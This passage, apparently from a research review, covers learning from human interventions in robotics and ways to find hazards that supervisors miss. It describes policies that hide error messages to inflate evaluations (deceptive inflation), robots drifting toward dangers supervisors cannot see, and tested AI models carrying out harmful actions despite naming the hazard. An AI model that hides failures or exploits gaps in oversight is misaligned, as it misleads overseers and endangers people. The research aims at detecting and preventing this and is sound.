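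In one example, a program installs two pieces of software, a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA. The driver is worth 1 and always installs correctly. CUDA is worth 10 if it installs and −5 if it fails. If it fails, the program can hide the error message, which lowers the score by a further 1 in this version. An evaluator who sees no message about CUDA can't tell whether the program hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

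| What the program does | True value (apparent value) when CUDA installs 50% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50% | True value (apparent value) when CUDA installs 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 (−2) | 1 (−4.4) |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 (3.5) | −2.5 (−2.5) |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 (4.5) | −3.4 (−2.9) |

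"Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. At 50% suspicion, a hidden failure has a true value of −5 but an apparent value of −2, halfway between −5 and the value of 1 for stopping early. Hiding errors therefore looks best, at 4.5, though showing them is actually better, and this is a case of deceptive inflation.

The second column shows overjustification. CUDA is so unlikely to install that the program should stop after the driver, but the evaluator would then suspect it of hiding something. Training therefore leads the program to try CUDA openly, which has a true value of −2.5 but shows the evaluator that nothing is hidden.

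Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The same state always gives the evaluator the same view.
- The policy has access to the full state, including the parts the evaluator can't see.
- The evaluator usually prefers the run that seems better, with occasional errors that follow a standard formula.
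- The evaluator's way of interpreting a view doesn't change as the policy changes.
- Training has unlimited comparisons, treats the evaluator as having seen everything, and finds the policy that looks best.

They also tested a learning method that was given exact information about what the evaluator saw and believed. It produced the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, shown in the first column of the table, the program kept hiding errors because the feedback was consistent with more than one set of true values.

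### From installing software to supervising robots

The theorem doesn't apply directly to RLIF, because a supervisor who intervenes isn't comparing two complete runs. The definitions still describe the kitchen fairly well. The route over the power strip is an example of deceptive inflation, because it looks better than it is and becomes more common for that reason. A robot might overjustify by holding every glass up to the camera before putting it away. Supervisors might interrupt it less, but it would have more chances to drop a glass.

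The analysis also assumes that evaluators know how good or bad each outcome is and are uncertain only about what happened. The supervisor who watched the descaler go into the bleach saw everything but misjudged the outcome. The effect on training should be the same, since the reward depends only on whether the supervisor intervenes, but Lang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case.

A robot may not observe the full state either. A policy without a camera view of the power strip can't learn to drip water only when nobody can see it, but it can still learn to reach across the worktop, because that only requires distinguishing one movement from another.

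As of October 2026, no published work seems to have shown a physical robot moving towards a hazard because its supervisors missed it. The grasping hand, the lunar lander and the software installer were all simulations. The RLIF tests used a real arm, but they measured task success, and neither the peg task nor the cloth task involved a known hidden danger.

This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because an ordinary experiment wouldn't reveal it. Researchers would need a hazard they could measure but the supervisors couldn't perceive. They could put a harmless pressure pad where the power strip would be, out of the camera's view, and count how often the robot touched it in each round of training. A rising count would show that training was moving the policy towards the hazard, provided a robot trained without the intervention penalty didn't show the same rise.

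### Whether imitation avoids the pull

Developers could avoid reinforcement learning by using pure imitation, which doesn't reward a policy for a low intervention rate. HG-DAgger, which learns only from corrections, would get no new examples of the route over the power strip unless a supervisor took over there.

That argument is sound for a single round of training with harmless corrections. But a supervisor who grows impatient with the slow route may take over and, unaware of the danger, steer the robot across the worktop. That correction becomes a human demonstration of the hazard, and HG-DAgger would give it full weight.

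Data selection can also restore the pull toward the quick route over repeated rounds. Suppose the robot learns by copying its own runs, but developers first discard every run with an intervention because they consider it a failure. If supervisors interrupt 4% of the slow runs and none of the quick ones, each round multiplies the odds of a quick run by 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A robot that starts with 10% quick runs and copies the remaining mix exactly reaches about 14% after 10 rounds and passes half after 54. If supervisors interrupt 20% of the slow runs, it passes half after only 10 rounds.

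This effect is much weaker than that of reinforcement learning, which can directly learn the route with the highest reward. A different rule could even reverse it. The storage rule that worked best for Sirius deletes the attempts with the fewest interventions first, so it would remove quick runs before slow ones.

Developers may also use interventions to decide which version of a policy to keep. Suppose they train two versions by imitation and test each 200 times. One always takes the slow route and prompts about eight interventions, while the other takes the quick route and prompts none. If they keep the second version because it needs less help, they select the hazard even though the training algorithm never used the intervention rate. Pure imitation therefore avoids steering a policy toward the hazard only if the corrections don't introduce it and developers don't favour runs or versions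 with fewer interventions.

### When interventions fall and accidents rise

A falling intervention rate is often a good sign. As a simulated hand in the RLIF experiments learned to turn a pen, its success rate rose and its intervention rate fell. The researchers treated the drop as evidence that the interventions carried useful information about the task. That inference was reasonable because they had measured success separately.

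When the lunar lander's supervisor watched for fast descents, policies trained with RLIF and with RIFT both learned to avoid stops, but only the RIFT policies landed. Someone who looked only at the number of stops would have thought both methods worked.

In the kitchen, the intervention rate can improve while safety gets worse. Suppose training increases the share of quick runs from 10% to 90%.

| Expected per 1,000 runs | Before training | After training |
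|---|---|---|
| Slow runs | 900 | 100 |
| Quick runs | 100 | 900 |
| Interventions | 36 | 4 |
| Harmful accidents | 1 | 9 |

Interventions fall by almost 90% while accidents increase ninefold. If each intervention carries a penalty of 1 and each accident a penalty of 100, the total penalty rises from 136 to 904. The supervisor may also come to trust the robot more and watch it less closely, which would reduce interventions further.

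A short safety test might not reveal the change. Even if the engineers could detect every accident, 100 runs of the new policy would have about a 40% chance of producing none.

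## How missed hazards can be found and added to the training data

Engineers cannot tell from a log without interventions whether a hazard occurred, so they need other sources of information. They can create hazards on purpose and count how many of them supervisors recognize, show supervisors more of what is happening, or get labels from sensors, specialists, simulations and AI models. These remedies address failures at different steps between a hazard and an intervention, so one that works for the jammed jar may not help with the descaler.

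### Staging known hazards to measure r

Engineers can measure the recognition probability, r, by staging a hazard. In the kitchen, they could fill a bleach bottle and a descaler bottle with water and have the robot pour one and then the other into the same bucket while a supervisor watches. The test puts nobody in danger, and the engineers know exactly when the supervisor should have intervened.

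Suppose supervisors flag 10 of 40 staged mixtures. The estimate of r is 0.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.40. If supervisors also flagged 12 real mixtures during ordinary running, the estimated number of real mixtures is

12 / 0.25 = 48

The interval for r implies that the robot mixed the liquids between about 30 (12 / 0.40) and about 85 (12 / 0.14) times. The number of flags also depends partly on chance, and allowing for that widens the range to roughly 23 to 100. The estimate is imprecise, but the robot probably mixed the liquids far more than 12 times.

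The calculation also assumes that r is the same for every supervisor. If all ten flags came from the one supervisor in four who knows chemistry, the 12 real flags probably came from that person's shifts too, and the log contains no direct evidence about the other shifts. Engineers should therefore record staged results separately for each supervisor.

The staging must also be convincing. Supervisors who know they are being tested will probably watch more carefully than usual, which would inflate the estimate of r.

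If supervisors flag none of the 40 staged mixtures, r is probably below about 0.07. The calculation then gives no estimate of how many real mixtures there were, as with the hidden dangers in the invented log. The result still shows that a lack of interventions is no evidence of safety for this hazard and that the engineers need labels from another source.

Staging also works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. An engineer who doesn't know that the mixture gives off chlorine will not stage it. Engineers could find hazards they don't know about in accident reports and safety standards, which some of the test-makers described earlier used for their scenes.

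### Training a robot on staged faults

Staged recordings can also serve as training data, since the engineers already know the correct labels. In a similar approach, Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (*ILeSiA*, 2024) taught a robot arm to pick up a peg, open a small door and put the peg back. They then deliberately spoiled some runs, for example by removing or turning the peg, and human supervisors labelled moments as safe or risky.

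Software trained on these labels gives each camera image a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is the predicted risk plus the software's uncertainty about that prediction, so an unfamiliar image also scores high. When the score is above 0.5, the robot pauses and asks the supervisor whether the situation is safe.

The score was right in 92% to 99% of test samples, depending on the task, for the types of fault used in training. It was right in 74% to 92% for new types, such as a human hand or tangled cables in the picture. An ordinary neural network was right in only 28% to 52% for the new types. Staging a few hazards can therefore help to catch others, as long as those others look unusual.

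The experiment did not measure r. Vanc and colleagues made sure the camera showed enough for a supervisor to identify the faults, and they used human labels as the correct answers. Their system also counts every frame of a run as safe if nobody raises a flag during that run.

In the kitchen, the robot might pause the first time it brings descaler to the bucket. A supervisor who doesn't know about the reaction would answer that this is safe, and training would lower the risk score for next time. The robot would have been right to pause, but the supervisor's answer would replace an ambiguous 0 with a label that is definitely wrong.

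### Displays of force and hidden surfaces

Better displays can show supervisors signs of a hazard that they would otherwise miss. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of display on people operating a pair of robot hands through a headset. One showed the force on each fingertip, either as a colour or as an arrow. In the first task, 15 people lifted a paper cup, moved it 45 cm and set it upright, three times with each display.

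| Outcome of 45 attempts | No force display | Colours | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup creased or crushed | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Cup dropped or not left upright | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| Success | 7 | 14 | 16 |

Operators who saw arrows crushed fewer cups, the only statistically significant difference in task outcomes. Their gain in overall success could be due to chance. They may have gripped so gently that the cup slipped, but the difference in drops could also be due to chance. Both displays made the task feel significantly less demanding.

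In the second task, 14 people tried to use a robot to lift a box by openings on its far side, which they could not see. In some attempts, they could move a virtual camera around a 3D model of the scene. In others, the modelled box was shown as partly transparent near the robot's fingers. Without force arrows, people succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the ordinary view and in 22 of 28 with each aid. With arrows, they succeeded in 16 attempts with the ordinary view, 20 with the movable camera and 23 with the transparent box. Shim and colleagues report these as descriptive results, without a significance test.

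People often moved the virtual camera to a position that did not show whether the fingers were in the openings, and the system did not let them choose another. A kitchen supervisor who did not suspect a problem with the power strip would also have no reason to look behind the robot's arm.

The virtual view could even be misleading, because it comes from a model built in advance and the system updates only the positions of the robot and the tracked object. If engineers had modelled the kitchen while it was dry, the view behind the arm would show a dry power strip even if water were running towards it. A second real camera would be safer for this hazard.

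These participants were controlling the robot hands, so the results may not carry over to people who only watch. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested people who were watching. Ten participants saw a cursor follow one of three moving targets and pressed a key to identify that target. A human operator, standing in for an automatic system, moved the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, a bar linked the participant's joystick to the operator's, so that the participant's hand moved with each command.

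Participants identified the correct target 88.3% of the time when they felt the commands through a moving joystick, 84.7% when they only saw the joystick move, and 86.6% when they neither felt nor saw the commands. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was significant. The average delay was 0.49 seconds when they felt the commands and 0.61 seconds when they neither felt nor saw them.

A command comes slightly before the movement it causes, so a supervisor who feels the command could get earlier warning that the robot is about to reach across the worktop. But the participants were working out the operator's target, and none of the targets was dangerous. A supervisor might feel exactly when the robot starts to tip the descaler and still see no reason to stop it.

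### Sensor limits and later review by specialists

A sensor limit, such as the force warning from the crowded cabinet or the temperature limit on a motor, can label a hazard without human judgement at the time. It can catch hazards that supervisors fail to notice or misjudge, but only if the robot measures the relevant quantity and someone has chosen a sensible limit for it.

Specialists could label other hazards by reviewing recordings afterwards. A chemist would recognize the descaler, and an electrician might spot a damaged cable. Unlike a live supervisor, reviewers can pause and replay the recording. They can also speed it up. At 60 times normal speed, a two-hour shift lasts two minutes, and an arm that sagged gradually all evening might visibly sink. The results for sped-up colour changes in the cartoon experiments support this idea.

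The amount of footage makes missed hazards hard to find. In the invented log of 10,000 segments, supervisors left 9,893 unflagged, and 93 of those contained a missed hazard. A random sample of 500 would include only about five of the 93. About two of those five would be hidden dangers, which even a specialist might not see in the recording.

Searching for particular events would be more efficient. A chemist could ask for every segment in which the robot handled two cleaning products within a few minutes. If several specialists review the same segment, one well-founded objection should be enough to mark it as dangerous, because a majority vote would have the same weakness as the rater agreement behind ASIMOV-2.0.

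How engineers use the new label depends on the training method. With Expert Intervention Learning, they could apply the rule for bad steps to the pour instead of the rule for unflagged ones. With Sirius, they could set the pour's weight to zero, and with reinforcement learning, they could add a penalty for it. HG-DAgger requires an example of what the robot should have done instead, so someone would have to record a demonstration of the robot putting the descaler away.

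### Failures generated in a digital twin

Engineers can also look for failures in a digital twin, a computer copy of the robot and its surroundings, where accidents do no damage. For *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built one from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran a trained policy in it about 500 times for each of two tasks, picking up a sweet and moving it to a bowl. They shifted objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30°, and disturbed the robot's actions. About 40% of the runs failed, providing many examples of failure without anyone having to notice a problem.

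Their software scores each step on whether the object is in view, whether it looks as it did in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A learned rule combines these into one number, h, which is negative when the task is likely to fail. A second number, Q, looks ahead along the rest of the run:

Q(now) = min(h(now), γ · Q(next step))

γ is a discount factor, which this example ignores. Suppose h is 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5 over four steps. The average is positive, but Q at the first step is −0.2, the lowest of the four values, because one bad step can ruin the run. If Q is negative for the action the policy proposes, the software makes small changes to the action until Q is no longer negative.

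On the real robot, the policy succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task with this correction. Without it, the policy succeeded in about 25% of attempts at one task and 20% at the other. The gain is very large, but objects were moved only as far in the tests as in training.

Ahmed and Begum also tested an alarm based on disagreement between five versions of the policy, much like the doubt measure in HG-DAgger. It separated safe from unsafe steps barely better than chance, scoring 0.525 where guessing scores 0.5. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the versions tended to choose the same wrong action. This is a good reason not to rely on disagreement alone to find missed hazards.

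The labels in *TAIL-Safe* still record task failure, not harm. If the kitchen robot holds the bottle correctly and pours all the descaler into the bucket, such labels would count the run as a success even if it caused harm. The twin can also overestimate success when the task involves physical contact, and it wrongly predicted success for about 8% of real grasp failures.

A simulation can check for harm if someone writes the necessary rules. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a safety test for AI models that control robots, tags each simulated liquid with the name of its substance. When the robot pours one liquid into another, the tag moves with it, and the test uses hand-written rules to check whether the result is dangerous. A simulated kitchen could test thousands of combinations this way and correctly label every chlorine reaction its rules cover. It would miss any other reactions, but a single chemist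 could write the rules for every robot a company runs.

### Mapping what the robot and the supervisor cannot see

Some hazards remain dangerous after labelling because the robot can't distinguish them from safe situations. If its cameras can't read the writing on a bucket, bleach may look the same as water. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues developed a way to map such cases in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances, which later treats an ambulance like any other vehicle.

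A situation, as the robot perceives it, is a blind spot if the robot's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. Suppose 20 buckets look identical to the robot, and a supervisor who knows chemistry stops it from pouring descaler into one of them. That one correction marks the whole group as a blind spot. Nineteen acceptable pours would not prove the group safe, because the twentieth bucket might contain bleach.

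The method collects these labels, estimates how reliable they are, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in situations nobody has labelled. The robot can then ask for help when the predicted chance of a blind spot is high. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, a player trained on corrections from a lenient supervisor asked for help on 14% of steps. It scored an average of −125, compared with −316 for a player that never asked and 13 for one that always did.

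Accuracy depended heavily on how the labels were collected. In another game, Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored a classifier's accuracy in new situations, with 1 being perfect. With a strict supervisor, the classifier scored 0.99 when it learned from labels for randomly chosen situations, but only 0.46 when it learned from corrections during play. The researchers considered random labelling unrealistic because people do not normally give feedback that way. However, specialists who review a log can judge randomly chosen moments, although the log contains only situations that the robot reached.

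This method accounts for the robot's limited view but not the supervisor's. It records an action as acceptable when the simulated supervisor does not interrupt. That supervisor always knows the true value of each action, but a person who doesn't know about chlorine would label every bucket acceptable.

The successor to this method drops the assumption of a perfect helper. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, train one model of the robot's blind spots and another of the human's. They first use demonstrations to predict what the person would do in each situation. They then test those predictions in the simulator, where they assume that the robot has learned to act optimally:

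ΔQ = Q(robot's action) − Q(person's predicted action)

If ΔQ exceeds a chosen limit, the method labels the situation as a human blind spot. Suppose the kitchen robot trained in a simulator with a rule about chlorine. In the simulator, putting the descaler away might be worth 5, and pouring it into bleach −20. If the person's demonstrations suggest that they would pour it, ΔQ is 25, so the method can detect the gap in their knowledge without anyone mixing the liquids.

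To find the robot's blind spots, the method looks for situations where the person acts differently from the robot and appears to use information that the robot learned to ignore. Whichever of the two is less likely to have a blind spot then takes control. The 2019 paper reports that this avoided dangerous errors in two test domains.

The method assumes that the robot and the person, between them, already use every important piece of information. If the simulator has no rule about chlorine and the supervisor has never heard of the reaction, both models will label the pour as safe.

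*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates mistakes people make because they can't perceive something from those caused by carelessness or lack of practice. In one experiment, people cooked from memory in a kitchen where the researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable, and the model inferred which errors came from that confusion. The model requires an observer who knows the true state of the kitchen and the correct action. Engineers have the same kind of knowledge when they stage a hazard for a supervisor. A supervisor who misses every staged hazard behind the robot's arm but few others probably needs another camera, while one whose misses follow no pattern may need shorter shifts.

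### AI models that recognize a hazard and act anyway

AI models trained on large amounts of text and images could help detect hazards that a supervisor misses, since their training data may cover dangers the supervisor does not know about. Recent tests suggest that such a model may detect a hazard and still not stop the robot.

*SayDo*, from November 2026, tested six AI models on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each instruction was harmless in itself, and the hazard appeared only in the scene or its records. For example, one task was to move a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models either answered questions about what a robot should do or controlled a simulated robot arm. If a model refused, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to continue.

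The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the simplest chat tests and carried it out in 47% of the tests with the simulated arm. All of the increase came from the three models whose parameters are publicly available. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, rose from 2% to 80%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

In one task, which closely resembles the descaler case, the robot had to prepare a solution from a bottle of bleach and a bottle of hydrochloric acid. The models mixed them in 19 of 60 simulator runs. In one of these runs, DeepSeek's reasoning called the chlorine "a genuine hazard worth flagging" and included a plan to report it after pouring. Across all settings, models described the hazard as dangerous before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. Alt notes that some models' visible reasoning is incomplete, so this figure can't be compared between models.

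Grover's *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (October 2026) found a similar gap on a real robot arm. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the arm, was told to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, or vitamins in a children's snack bowl. It never refused, and it attempted the dangerous action in all 15 trials. It completed the action four times, and the other attempts failed because of handling problems. Harm came up in only 3 of its 464 calls to the robot.

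The same model was then shown the instruction and the first camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry the instruction out. It declined all 15, citing the danger, and accepted all 15 harmless versions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. With so few trials, the true refusal rate while acting could be as high as 20%, but the model still very clearly refused more often when asked than when acting.

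GPT-6 Astra was also among the GPT models that rarely acted unsafely in *SayDo*, so the gap is not a fixed property of the model. The control systems may explain the difference. In *SayDo*, the model could speak to the operator and stop at any time. In Grover's system, it could only move the joints, declare the task done, or give up on an impossible goal. Neither study tested this by changing only the options available to the model.

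### A separate model that only judges

A separate model that only judges hazards should avoid the misses that come from being busy with the task. Grover's result supports this, but the question was easy because the dangers were clear from the words of the instruction and the model had to answer only once, before the robot moved. The kitchen robot is told to tidy up, and the danger arises only when it picks up the descaler, so the judge would have to check again before each pour. Grover also ran the check on recorded images, so the study does not show how well the check works on a moving robot.

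*HazardArena* (2026) tested two judges on a larger set of scenes. Given both the picture and a description of the planned action, the first judge stopped 87% of the dangerous actions and wrongly refused 15% of the safe ones, while the second stopped 83% and wrongly refused 14%. Without the picture, the first judge stopped every dangerous action but refused 30% of the safe ones. With only the picture, it refused everything. The judges evidently depended heavily on the description, so a kitchen judge would need a description of the robot's next action as well as the camera image.

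A judge can also give the wrong answer because the picture is unclear. In one *SayDo* task, a cotton curtain hangs a few centimetres above a candle. When models answered from a photograph, they approved lighting the candle in 57 of 60 cases, sometimes only after pressure from the operator. When they read a description instead, they approved it in 29. The distance between the curtain and the wick is hard to judge from a photograph. These numbers are approximate because an AI model scored the answers, and human checking produced different scores for some candle answers.

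*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that AI observers detected household hazards best at five images a second. They missed brief events at lower rates, and the extra images at higher rates added noise. Slow-building faults would probably need images spaced much further apart, such as one from the start of the shift compared with one from each hour after it. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that AI models could warn before unsafe events in three robot case studies. The best choice of model and images depended on the safety goal, and all the tests used recordings.

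### False alarms and shared blind spots

False alarms are a serious problem because most moments are safe. Suppose the *HazardArena* judge with the lower false-alarm rate checked the 9,893 unflagged segments as accurately as it did in that test. It would catch about 77 of the 93 missed hazards and raise about 1,350 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 18 would be real. This estimate is optimistic because 40 of the 93 hazards are hidden dangers that the camera may not show.

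Some models do much worse. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examined AI models that look for workers at risk of being hit by construction machines. On one set of photographs, a model correctly identified 93% of the hazards but only 11% of the safe scenes. It labeled almost every worker near a machine unsafe, largely regardless of where the worker stood. A kitchen model with the same fault would raise an alarm whenever a bottle of bleach was in view. The paper warns that operators who receive so many alarms may turn them off. It recommends testing models on pairs of pictures that show the same objects, with one picture safe and the other dangerous because of where the objects are.

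The alarms are easier to handle if they go to a specialist after the shift instead of interrupting the supervisor. The *HazardArena* judge would reduce the number of segments the specialist has to review from 9,893 to about 1,430, and the share of those segments containing a real hazard would rise from about 1% to 5%. A false alarm would take a few seconds of the specialist's time. The robot would still pour the descaler that evening, but engineers could label the pour before the next round of training.

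AI observers may miss the same hazards as people. A model that receives only the head camera's picture has no more information about the water behind the arm than the supervisor does. Developers may also have trained or tested it on labels from people who did not recognize the danger. Its overall accuracy therefore matters less than its accuracy on the hazards that supervisors miss.

Researchers can stage hazards to measure directly how many an AI model catches that supervisors miss. Suppose supervisors flag 10 of 40 staged hazards and the model flags 20. If the model's 20 include all of the supervisors' 10, it catches 10 that they missed, for a combined total of 20. If the two sets do not overlap, it catches 20 that they missed, for a combined total of 30, and is twice as useful with the same score.

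Someone must also decide what happens when the model and the supervisor disagree. In *SayDo*, models that had first refused while controlling the robot gave way to pressure in 22% of cases, usually after a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 such episodes, but gave way to the operator in another 54. A supervisor who has never heard of chlorine gas is likely to offer this kind of reassurance. Alt suggests requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge the specific hazard. The system could also save every overruled warning for a specialist to review, so that the supervisor's confidence does not determine the training label.
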